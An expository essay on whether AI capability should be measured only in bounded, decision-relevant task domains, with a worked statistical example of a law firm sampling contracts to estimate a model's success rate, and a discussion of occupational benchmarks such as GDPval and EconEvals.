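# Measuring AI Capability Only in Bounded, Decision-Relevant Task Domains

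## Why some say only bounded measures are needed

AI capability evaluation is the practice of finding out what an AI system can do, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the results. For much of the field's history, choosing the tasks was fairly easy because most systems had one job. Evaluators of a chess program, for example, counted its wins. But a single large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft contracts, write software, answer medical questions and carry out long computer tasks by itself. People who buy, regulate or make forecasts about these models want to know how capable they are, and some organisations answer with a general capability number, a single figure that summarises a model's performance across many kinds of task. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores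 from multiple tests into one general measure, according to the group's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

Critics doubt that any such figure can mean what its name suggests, since a general system faces an open-ended range of tasks and any test covers only a few of them. One reply grants this and denies that it matters. Nobody, on this view, needs to measure total generality. A law firm wants to know whether a model can review its contracts, and a government wants to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and each of them can have a test for that. Such a test yields a bounded measure, meaning a measure of performance on one stated set of tasks, with no claim about tasks outside it. The measure is decision-relevant if some of its possible results would change what a named decision-maker does. (If the law firm would buy the model whatever the score, the score is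 not decision-relevant, however accurate it may be.)

### Four terms and a driving test

The task domain of a driving test, meaning the set of tasks about which someone claims capability, is driving a car on a country's public roads. The examiner cannot watch the candidate on every road in every kind of weather, so they watch for about half an hour on a few local routes and infer whether the candidate can do the other driving that a licence permits.

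In AI, a benchmark corresponds to a driving test's route and marking sheet. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. Sharing the framework makes results comparable, just as two driving candidates' marks are comparable only if both drove similar routes and lost points for the same faults.

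Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park might measure parking very precisely but provide little information about safety in traffic. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies the idea to mathematical olympiad problems: anyone who treats success on these problems as evidence of reasoning has to ask whether the problems capture all the components of reasoning, and only those. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this showed remarkably little about whether GPT-4 could practise law, because the exam emphasizes subject knowledge and neglects practical skills that are much harder to test in a standard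 format.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed useful for unusually long, as clearly saturated.

### The objection

Set out in premises, the case against measuring general capability is short.

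1. A general system faces an unlimited range of tasks, and the range keeps changing.
2. Any test set is finite.
3. Nobody has a rule for drawing a sample from the whole range.
4. **Therefore** a score on a test set supports no claim about general capability.

John Burden, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the fullest defence of the idea that the range of tasks is unlimited. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that greater generality adds more than a fixed, finite number of new uses, because users can combine tasks however they like, such as by asking for the solution to an equation in Latin verse. Each task also has endless instances, as with mazes of every size and layout. Evaluators then face the "curse of dimensionality", where the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. If tasks vary in three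 ways, with ten settings each, covering every combination takes a thousand tests, but if they vary in ten ways, it takes ten billion.

The finiteness of the test set does little damage by itself. Pollsters question a thousand people and estimate the opinions of a hundred million, and they can do so because they have a rule that gives each person a known chance of selection. The missing rule is what does the work in the argument, and a formula from Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, makes the gap visible. The average performance of a system π on a set of problems M is

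Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every problem μ in M.

Here R is the system's score on a problem, E takes the average over repeated attempts, and p is a probability distribution that sets how much each problem counts. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on legal drafting, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the two kinds of work count equally, both models average 0.7. If coding makes up 70% of the weight, A scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66, while at 30% B scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. The ranking changes with the weights even though the models stay the same. An evaluator who wants to measure "general" capability therefore has to choose p, because there is no natural default.

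Benchmark builders have often chosen their tasks for convenience. Raji and colleagues compare the result to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that claims to hold everything. It has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that opens onto the street. Their main example from language processing is GLUE, a benchmark that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. Of the remaining tasks, four concerned inference between sentences and two concerned paraphrase and similarity. A high score on GLUE therefore showed only that a model could do these particular tasks.

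Having a p would still not be enough for someone worried about a dangerous failure, who cares about the system's worst result anywhere in M. That result can be very bad even when the average is excellent. Burden's concern is largely of this kind, because an evaluator cannot know in advance whether an untested combination of tasks will produce an unsafe response.

One version of the objection goes too far by treating general capability as an empty idea. Some people draw this conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which state that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo answers that the theorems need assumptions that real problems do not plausibly meet, roughly that every conceivable problem is as likely as its opposite. Under many more realistic distributions, one system can be better than another on average, though it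 is hard for the evaluator to defend the choice of distribution.

### The reply, in three claims

The reply, often shortened to "just test for what you care about," contains three claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

- (a) Every use of a capability figure serves some decision.
- (b) Each such decision has a task domain that someone can bound.
- (c) Once evaluators have measured those domains, nothing useful is left for a general number to do.

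If (a) and (b) hold, the decision determines M and p, which were missing according to the objection. For the law firm, M is the kinds of contract it handles, and p is how often each kind arrives.

In favour of (a), Burden observes that evaluation is for prediction, since anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably well on future instances of some task. Toner (2026) wants people to stop using the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and name the specific milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research. (a) is harder to apply when nobody is about to deploy anything. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford describes a policy researcher and a machine-learning researcher who argue endlessly over benchmarks because one wants scores to certify readiness and the other wants them to guide progress. A laboratory that uses a score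 as a guide is making decisions of a sort, about what to work on next. But if those count as decisions, (a) becomes easy to defend and (b) becomes much harder, because the task domain of "what to work on next" has no clear boundary.

For occupations, (b) looks promising because inventories such as O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, already list the tasks that each job involves. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. Sharply bounded tasks may therefore make test scores a worse guide to performance on the job.

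Claim (c) is the boldest of the three and does not follow from the other two. Universities admit students on standardised tests because they expect the scores to predict success in courses that the tests don't cover. A general capability number might be useful in the same way for domains that nobody has tested yet. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view and recommends tracking key milestones or zones of capability directly, without combining them into a single number.

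### Tasks and abilities

This dispute rests on an older question about what a test should measure. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation in the 2014 lecture text that supplied the formula above. *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) gave the distinction its settled form, as a move from the first kind of measurement to the second. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the tasks it was built for, while ability-oriented evaluation measures a property that lets the system do well across a range of tasks, including ones it has never met. Hernández-Orallo holds that specialised systems call for task-oriented evaluation and general systems for ability-oriented evaluation. In this scheme a task is an instrument, like a thermometer, and an ability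 is a construct that an evaluator infers from the readings. Spatial ability, for instance, is necessary but not sufficient for driving a car.

Burden makes nearly the same distinction, between performance and capability. Suppose an agent solves every maze up to 20 squares wide and fails on anything larger. It scores 50% on a test where half the mazes are that small, and 90% on a test where nine in ten are. An evaluator who reports "solves mazes up to width 20" gives the same answer in both cases, and can also predict whether the agent will solve the next maze. But the evaluator has to know what makes a task hard, which is much less obvious for legal questions than for mazes, where width is easy to measure.

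Researchers have begun to try this on language models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a method published in *Nature*, rates tasks and models on the same capability scales, then compares the ratings to predict how a model will perform on tasks it has not yet attempted.

### Who holds what

Raji and colleagues give the historical case for bounded tests. The common-task method that became modern benchmarking grew up in the 1980s around speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers could check a test against a practical job. They want benchmarks to return to "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". Their best argument comes from Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher whom they quote. She points out that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. The same accuracy can be good enough for one decision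 and too low for another, so an average over both is of very little use. For broader questions about a model, they recommend other methods, such as audits, adversarial tests and close analysis of errors.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of general capability has any particular significance for businesses or policymakers. Even when capabilities are general, people have to make AI useful in a largely domain-specific way, and the gap between capability and usefulness differs from one domain to another. This supports giving up a general capability score. But the essay also casts doubt on the idea that a test can stand in for a job, since it calls it a "category error" to ask in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their work. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets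 AI run experiments on patients.

Their more recent work, with Kapoor as lead author, emphasizes long, messy, real tasks as a complement to benchmarks. In the first such trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers stress that such a trial can show what an agent is able to do but cannot cleanly rank one model against another.

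*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, makes the most sweeping attack on generality. It argues that finite resources spread over unlimited tasks leave almost nothing for each, so a system that concentrates on folding proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues don't see humans as a counterexample, since Magnus Carlsen is superb at chess by human standards but poor by a computer's. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable. They answer that with finite time and memory it can learn only a tiny fraction of that. Their case for specialised systems does not straightforwardly support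 bounded tests, however, because they call testing skills one at a time "Sisyphean" and would measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Beyond the tasks humans can do, they count only those with "utility", which they leave undefined.

On the other side, Hernández-Orallo's best reason is that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo points out that computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, using completely different methods. Someone who had measured only chess would have learned little about Go. The tasks in a job also change, and AI is speeding up that change, so a list of tasks becomes outdated while an estimate of the underlying abilities might not.

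Burden's reason is safety. A deployed system will face situations that no test included, and an evaluator who knows only the pass rate on a fixed set of tests has no principled way to predict what will happen in them.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also want to measure breadth, but they think that positing an underlying "intelligence" adds nothing. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a possibly infinite set of tasks, weighted by a probability measure Q. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a robot that fails at polo. An evaluator who fixes the list of tasks runs the same risk if the tasks that matter change. They add that two models with equal averages can fail on different tasks, one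 on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so evaluators should plot success against difficulty and look at the shape of the curve. They ask evaluators to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks when they run the test, but their definition takes Q as given and leaves open what the sample should represent.

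## From a decision to a test sample and an estimate

Dhar and colleagues take the weights on different tasks as given, but someone with a decision to make can often supply them. For instance, the law firm considering a model for the first review of its contracts can take the weights from its records, test the model on a sample of contracts and estimate how it would do on the rest. This reasoning from a sample to a task domain is called domain-sampling inference. *Test Scores as Samples*, a chapter on the theory of testing, links it to "behavior domain theory", which treats a test score as a sample from a universe of possible observations. The chapter argues that even this theory relies on minimal causal assumptions, without which there would be no reason to expect test results to carry over to the domain. For the firm, one such assumption is that the vendor will not replace the model after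 the test.

The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real firm.

### The decision

The firm starts by working out which result would change its decision. Say that a successful review saves $30 of a lawyer's time and a failed one costs $70, mostly because somebody has to find the mistake and redo the work. If P is the share of reviews that succeed, the average gain per contract in dollars is

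30P − 70(1 − P) = 100P − 70.

The gain is zero when P is 0.70. The firm makes money from using the model above this break-even rate and loses money below it. The break-even rate is the cost of a failure divided by the sum of that cost and the saving from a success. Both dollar figures have to come from the firm's own accounts, and they matter as much as the test does. If a failure actually cost $90, the break-even rate would be 0.75.

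The firm also needs to be able to act on the result when it arrives. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one company's programme for evaluating its AI agents, argues that an evaluation has value only if it leads to a repair that would not have happened without it. The company received findings every fortnight for five months but changed its production system only three times. This suggests that it was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, though bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

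### Listing and weighting the work

The sampling frame is the list of tasks from which an evaluator draws the test sample. For the firm, the obvious frame is its register of last year's contracts. An evaluator studying a whole occupation needs a wider list, as OpenAI did for its GDPval benchmark. The firm must also decide what counts as a success, and its staff may disagree. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, recommend that an organisation turn these views into named, explicitly defined things to measure. Suppose the firm decides that a review succeeds if a lawyer would send it to the client without corrections.

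Few benchmark builders sample from a frame in this way. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined task space for any of their content. Of the 445, 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. One example in the review is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

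In the firm's register, 50% of the contracts are confidentiality agreements, 30% are supplier contracts and 20% are leases. The firm uses these shares as weights. Burden points out that weights can either follow how often each instance occurs naturally or deliberately favour the more important ones. The firm weights by frequency because the dollar figures already account for importance.

Grouping makes the estimate more precise if the groups differ enough from one another. *Stratified Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2012), a set of Carnegie Mellon course notes, shows this with three urns of 100 balls each, in which 10%, 50% and 90% of the balls are yellow. Drawing ten balls from each urn gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for the overall share of yellow balls, while drawing 30 from the combined urns gives about 17. But if the shares are 10%, 20% and 30%, grouping is very slightly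 worse than ignoring the urns.

### Drawing the sample

The firm now picks 40 contracts of each kind at random, and a lawyer marks the model's reviews. Hernández-Orallo objects to testing the most common items first, even though they cover most of the work, because such a selection is highly predictable and systems will specialise in those items. Hernández-Orallo's own example, which is closer to the firm's plan, draws ten exercises from each of five unequal clusters in a repository of 300, then corrects for cluster size.

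Random selection matters more than sample size. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show this with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users graded every response, so the researchers knew the true average satisfaction. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The law firm would make the same mistake if it tested the model on contracts that lawyers remembered as troublesome.

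If an evaluator has to select some items more often than others but knows each item's chance of selection, they can correct for this by weighting each result by one divided by that chance. An item with a 1-in-10 chance then counts for ten. An evaluator who doesn't know the chances has to model the selection process, and can't tell from the marked sample whether that model is right.

### The estimate

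| Contract | Weight (w) | Successes out of 40 | Success rate (p) | Average gain per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | 0.5 | 36 | 0.9 | +$20 |
| Supplier contracts | 0.3 | 28 | 0.7 | $0 |
| Leases | 0.2 | 16 | 0.4 | −$30 |

The estimate for the whole domain multiplies each success rate by its weight and adds the results:

P = Σ w·p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.74.

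At this rate the firm gains $4 per contract on average. The success rate has to be weighted because leases make up a third of the test but only a fifth of the work. Without weights, it would be 80 out of 120, or 0.67, and the firm would reject the model.

Another random draw of contracts would have given a somewhat different figure. The variance of the estimate, which describes how much it would vary from draw to draw, is

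Var(P) = Σ w²·p(1 − p)/n = (0.0225 + 0.0189 + 0.0096)/40 = 0.001275,

where n is the number of test tasks in each group. (Junker's version includes a correction for samples that take up a large share of the population, which hardly matters if the firm handles thousands of contracts.) The square root of the variance is 0.036, and 1.96 times that is 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.81. If the firm repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

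Splitting the 120 tests by the standard rule, due to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, would narrow the margin only from 7.0 points to 6.9. The rule gives each group a share of the tests in proportion to its weight times the spread of its results, which here means 47 confidentiality agreements, 43 supplier contracts and 30 leases.

### Does the result settle the decision?

The test doesn't show that the firm would make money, at least by the usual standard, because the interval includes the break-even rate of 0.70. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of $3 per contract to a gain of $11. To raise the lower end of the interval to 0.70, the firm would need a margin of 0.04, which requires about 123 tasks of each kind, or 369 in all, by the variance formula.

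Even 123 may be too few. The calculation assumes that the larger test would produce the same success rates as the smaller one. If the true rate is 0.74, the new estimate will be below 0.74 about half the time, and the interval will then include 0.70. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes 0.70, the firm needs about 250 tasks of each kind. Evaluators using *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, are supposed to justify their sample size with a calculation like this and report the smallest effect they could have detected. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

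The extra testing may not be worth the money. If the firm had to choose today and cared only about average gain, it should use the model, because its best estimate is above break-even. If we treat the interval as a spread of probabilities, the true rate has roughly a 13% chance of being below 0.70, and the firm's average loss from that possibility is about 24 cents per contract. If a lawyer charged $20 to mark each contract, testing another 249 would cost about $5,000. The firm would have to handle more than 20,000 contracts to recover that, even if the larger test removed all doubt.

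If the firm can choose which contracts go to the model, it may do better to decide separately for each type. The interval for confidentiality agreements lies entirely above 0.70 and the interval for leases entirely below it, so only supplier contracts are in doubt. Using the model only for confidentiality agreements would bring in $10 per contract, averaged over all the firm's contracts, compared with $4 for using it on everything. Kawano and colleagues call this kind of separate reporting disaggregated evaluation, and they warn that a single headline score can hide such differences.

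Separate results also let the firm recalculate P if its mix of work changes. If leases grew from 20% to 30% of the work and confidentiality agreements shrank to 40%, P would fall to 0.69 without any change in the model. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a choice between pooling all the data to estimate performance on one fixed mixture of tasks and keeping a guarantee for each group so that others can reweight the results later. Keeping separate guarantees tends to reduce precision, because each group has only its own data.

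Firms with a lot of logged work can spend less on marking by using prediction-powered inference. An automatic grader, often another language model, scores all the work, and people mark a random sample to measure the grader's average error. For example, if the grader passes 80% of 1,000 logged reviews, and its pass rate on a random 100 is six percentage points higher than that of lawyers marking the same reviews, the corrected estimate is 74%. Because the correction removes the grader's systematic error, a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the marked sample is random.

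### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on the domain

The figure of 0.74 can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items the test might have contained.

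Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same contract. Rerunning the 120 contracts would then produce the same 80 successes, and the firm would know the model's weighted benchmark accuracy exactly. But it would be no surer about next month's contracts, because all the uncertainty comes from which contracts the firm happened to draw. The seven-point margin applies to generalized accuracy, which is what the firm needs.

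Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard may therefore correctly rank one model above another on its own questions, yet give a buyer no good reason to prefer that model for similar questions elsewhere.

The report also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more between table problems than between logic questions. A firm can manage steady failures more easily because it can learn which contracts to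 keep away from the model. Keller and colleagues estimate both sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system. These statistical models often give narrower intervals than simple averages do, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### The theory behind a score

When the firm averages its results, it assumes a definition of capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that all evaluators do this, usually without saying so. Reporting average accuracy amounts to using classical test theory, in which each score is a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. Item response theory is a statistical model that instead places test-takers and questions on one scale, so that success on hard questions is evidence of greater ability.

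Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven small open models on eight tasks. The rankings mostly agreed, but one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and received a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. They also tried theories that infer separate skills, and the estimates depended on which theory they used. Under one theory, poor results on film recommendations counted against a model's "social reasoning" because the theory included no other skill that could explain them. Under a theory that also included world knowledge, the same answers produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

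Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in a four-part "Evaluation Card". It covers what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the evaluator modelled or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. To the objection that benchmarks are just engineering tools for quick comparison, so ambiguity is acceptable, they reply that quick comparisons are legitimate but still depend on assumptions about which variation is meaningful.

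Averaging is the right theory for the firm's purposes. A successful review saves $30 whether the contract is easy or hard, so the firm has no reason to give extra credit for difficulty. It would need a different theory to predict how the model would handle a new kind of contract, or to combine its own test with a general capability number.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states that a more general inference from a score requires stronger conditions and more extensive evidence. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5's score of 87% on GPQA, which Anthropic reported under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Different people might read the score as proof of such reasoning, as a sign that the model can write a research paper, or as a sign that it can help with school homework. Reuel is unconvinced by the first reading,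 because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in only three sciences.

### From test conditions to conditions of use

Educational testers use a framework from the measurement theorist Michael Kane to check each step from performance to decision. *Validation of educational assessments* describes its four inferences. The evaluator infers a score from an observed performance, then a level of performance in the test setting from several scores, then performance in real life, and finally a decision. Any of these inferences can fail. For example, the lawyer who marks the reviews may miss an error, or the test may have been too small.

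The step from test to real life is often the weakest. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that an evaluator should record, including how the tester accessed the model, its settings, the tools available to it and its computing budget. If the firm tested the model with clean text files and a library of past contracts, but its staff will paste in scanned pages and have no library, 0.74 measures performance under conditions that will never occur in use. Jo and Wilson add that phrasing, settings and earlier conversation shift AI results systematically, so these effects will not average out as random noise would. A fall of more than four points between test and use would erase the firm's gain.

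The firm can check for such a fall by having lawyers mark a sample of live reviews during a trial period. This sample has to be random too. Kawano and colleagues observe that the live interactions a human grader sees have often been picked out by a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention, so they do not represent the rest.

### Work that is missing from the list

All of this takes place inside the frame. Suppose that one contract in ten never entered the register because clients send it straight to a partner. These are odd documents, such as franchise agreements or contracts in other languages, and the model succeeds on only 20% of them. The true rate is then

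0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.686.

The firm now loses $1.40 on the average contract when it expected to gain $4, so the right choice is the opposite of the one its test supported. Testing more contracts from the same register would make the firm more confident in the wrong choice. With 12,300 contracts of each listed kind, the 95% interval would run from 0.736 to 0.744. If the success rate on unlisted contracts is 0.2, they reverse the right choice once they exceed about 7% of the total.

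The firm can partly guard against missing tasks by logging the next 200 contracts that arrive by any route and counting those that fit none of its three groups. If it finds none, it can be about 95% confident that such contracts make up less than 1.5% of the work, and even if the model failed on all of them, P would stay near 0.73. But this check covers only the work that arrives during those weeks. Adopting the model may also change the work, since lawyers who find it quick may start giving it jobs that nobody listed. The estimate therefore assumes that the register lists the tasks that matter, and sampling from the register cannot test this.

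## Building tests from occupational inventories

The law firm could draw its test sample from its own register of contracts. Someone measuring how well a model does the work of lawyers in general, of accountants, or of the whole US workforce has no such register. The usual substitute is O*NET, a public inventory that covers a whole economy. It is therefore the best case for claim (b), that someone can bound the task domain of each decision.

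### What O*NET lists

According to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026), O*NET lists 1,016 occupations, 2,087 "detailed work activities" and 18,796 tasks. Each task belongs to a single occupation. A detailed work activity, such as "Maintain medical records" or "Write computer programming code", is broader and can include tasks from several occupations.

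The tasks also have ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. Most come from questionnaires filled in by people working in the occupation. The Department of Labor updates the occupations in batches, so the ratings for one job can be years older than those for another. The list of occupations changes too. Wan and colleagues wanted to reuse the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark but had to drop buyers and purchasing agents because O*NET release 30.2 does not include that occupation.

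The inventory lists 17 tasks for software developers. One, in Wan and colleagues' wording, is "modifying existing software to fix errors, adapt to new hardware, or improve performance". A developer who spends a minute correcting a misspelt button label is doing this task. So is a team that spends two years moving a bank's payment system onto new servers, or someone who works out why a hospital's booking page takes 40 seconds to load on Monday mornings. A model could be excellent at one of these jobs and hopeless at another, and the task statement doesn't show how often each comes up.

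### How GDPval chooses and grades its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI turned this inventory into a test. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector it took about five occupations, choosing those with the largest total pay among the occupations whose work was mostly digital. The language model GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task of an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with each task weighted by its O*NET ratings.

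Task weights can determine whether GDPval includes an occupation. Suppose an occupation has three tasks, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the two lighter ones are done on a computer. It counts as 50% digital, so GDPval excludes it, although two of its three tasks are digital. Workers in the 44 occupations that qualified earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

Professionals with at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product that the professional made in response, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET's tasks so that the set would spread across the occupation, and at least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation, and each takes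 an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

To grade an answer, another professional in the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work or calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three answers per task from each model and had three people grade each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model on the public tasks. One comparison takes over an hour, so grading a single model takes about a working year of expert time.

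The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Two expert graders reach the same verdict only 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to save money agrees with the experts 66% of the time.

### What a GDPval score counts

GDPval scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, released in 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the original 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. Graders particularly liked its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

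Part of any such gain can come from how people run the model. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points with a general prompt that told it to check its work, look at the rendered pages and be less wordy.

Patwardhan and colleagues hoped that the win rate would escape saturation, because evaluators could replace the human expert with ever stronger models as the opponent. Something close to this has happened, and the unit of the score changed with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings. Elo is the system that chess players use, in which the gap d between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other:

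expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. By the usual formula, the 254-point gap between the two GPT models means that Sol's work should beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Ratings like these can keep rising for as long as models improve. But a buyer who sees only Sol's rating cannot tell how often its work would satisfy someone who would otherwise hire a professional, which the win rate was meant to measure.

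The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, omit GDPval, but Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the new model on the GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also includes GDPval-AA among the ten tests it combines into its Intelligence Index, so a test built around named occupations now contributes to a general capability score.

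Other researchers have changed the task domain. For example, *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) drops 19 of the 220 public tasks because they are multimodal, including several from film and video editors and audio technicians. It also grades the remaining 201 against a checklist instead of against a human's work. Its "GDPval" results therefore use a different measure and a different set of tasks from OpenAI's.

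Results also depend on which humans the model is compared with. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used two expert versions of each public task, supplied by Snorkel AI, one by a professional working alone and one by a professional using Claude. With another language model as the judge, GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched or beat the assisted professionals only about half as often as the unassisted ones. For a company whose staff already use chatbots, the assisted professional is the right comparison, and a score against unassisted experts will overstate how well the model compares with its staff.

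Zeinali and colleagues' results also show that the public tasks reveal little about any one job. GLM 5.2 won or tied 60% of the legal tasks, but there are only five of them, so the 95% interval runs from 20% to 100%. The law firm's break-even point of 70% falls inside that interval, so the firm could not base a decision on the result.

Averaging over all the tasks produces a much narrower interval but requires choosing weights. With five public tasks per occupation, an unweighted average counts every occupation equally, so five arts and media occupations that employ about 380,000 people have the same influence as five office and administrative occupations that employ 6 million. Zeinali and colleagues instead divide each sector's share of GDP among its occupations according to employment, which gives the office jobs 13.9% of the total weight and the arts jobs 7.1%. Their weights are more defensible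 for a claim about the economy, but they would not be useful to a television studio.

### Queries from chat logs and from role-play

GDPval covers under 5% of US occupations, and extending it the same way would be very expensive. Wan and colleagues released EconEvals in July 2026 to cover the remaining occupations. They estimate that its queries cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

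EconEvals takes its queries from real use where it can. The researchers collected about 4.5 million conversations from public datasets of people talking to chatbots. Checking each conversation against all 2,087 work activities would have taken about 9.4 billion comparisons, so they used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar ones quickly. They picked the 200 activities with the most promising matches and retrieved the 300 closest conversations for each task under those activities. Cheap language models removed the obvious mismatches, and more expensive ones examined the rest. After the researchers also removed low-quality and non-work queries, 143 activities (6.9% of the total) had at least 50 queries each.

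The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand and found that 91% were right. They estimate that an exhaustive search, at 300 times the cost, would have covered at most 38.6% of activities. So more than 60% of the activities on the list hardly appear in public chat logs.

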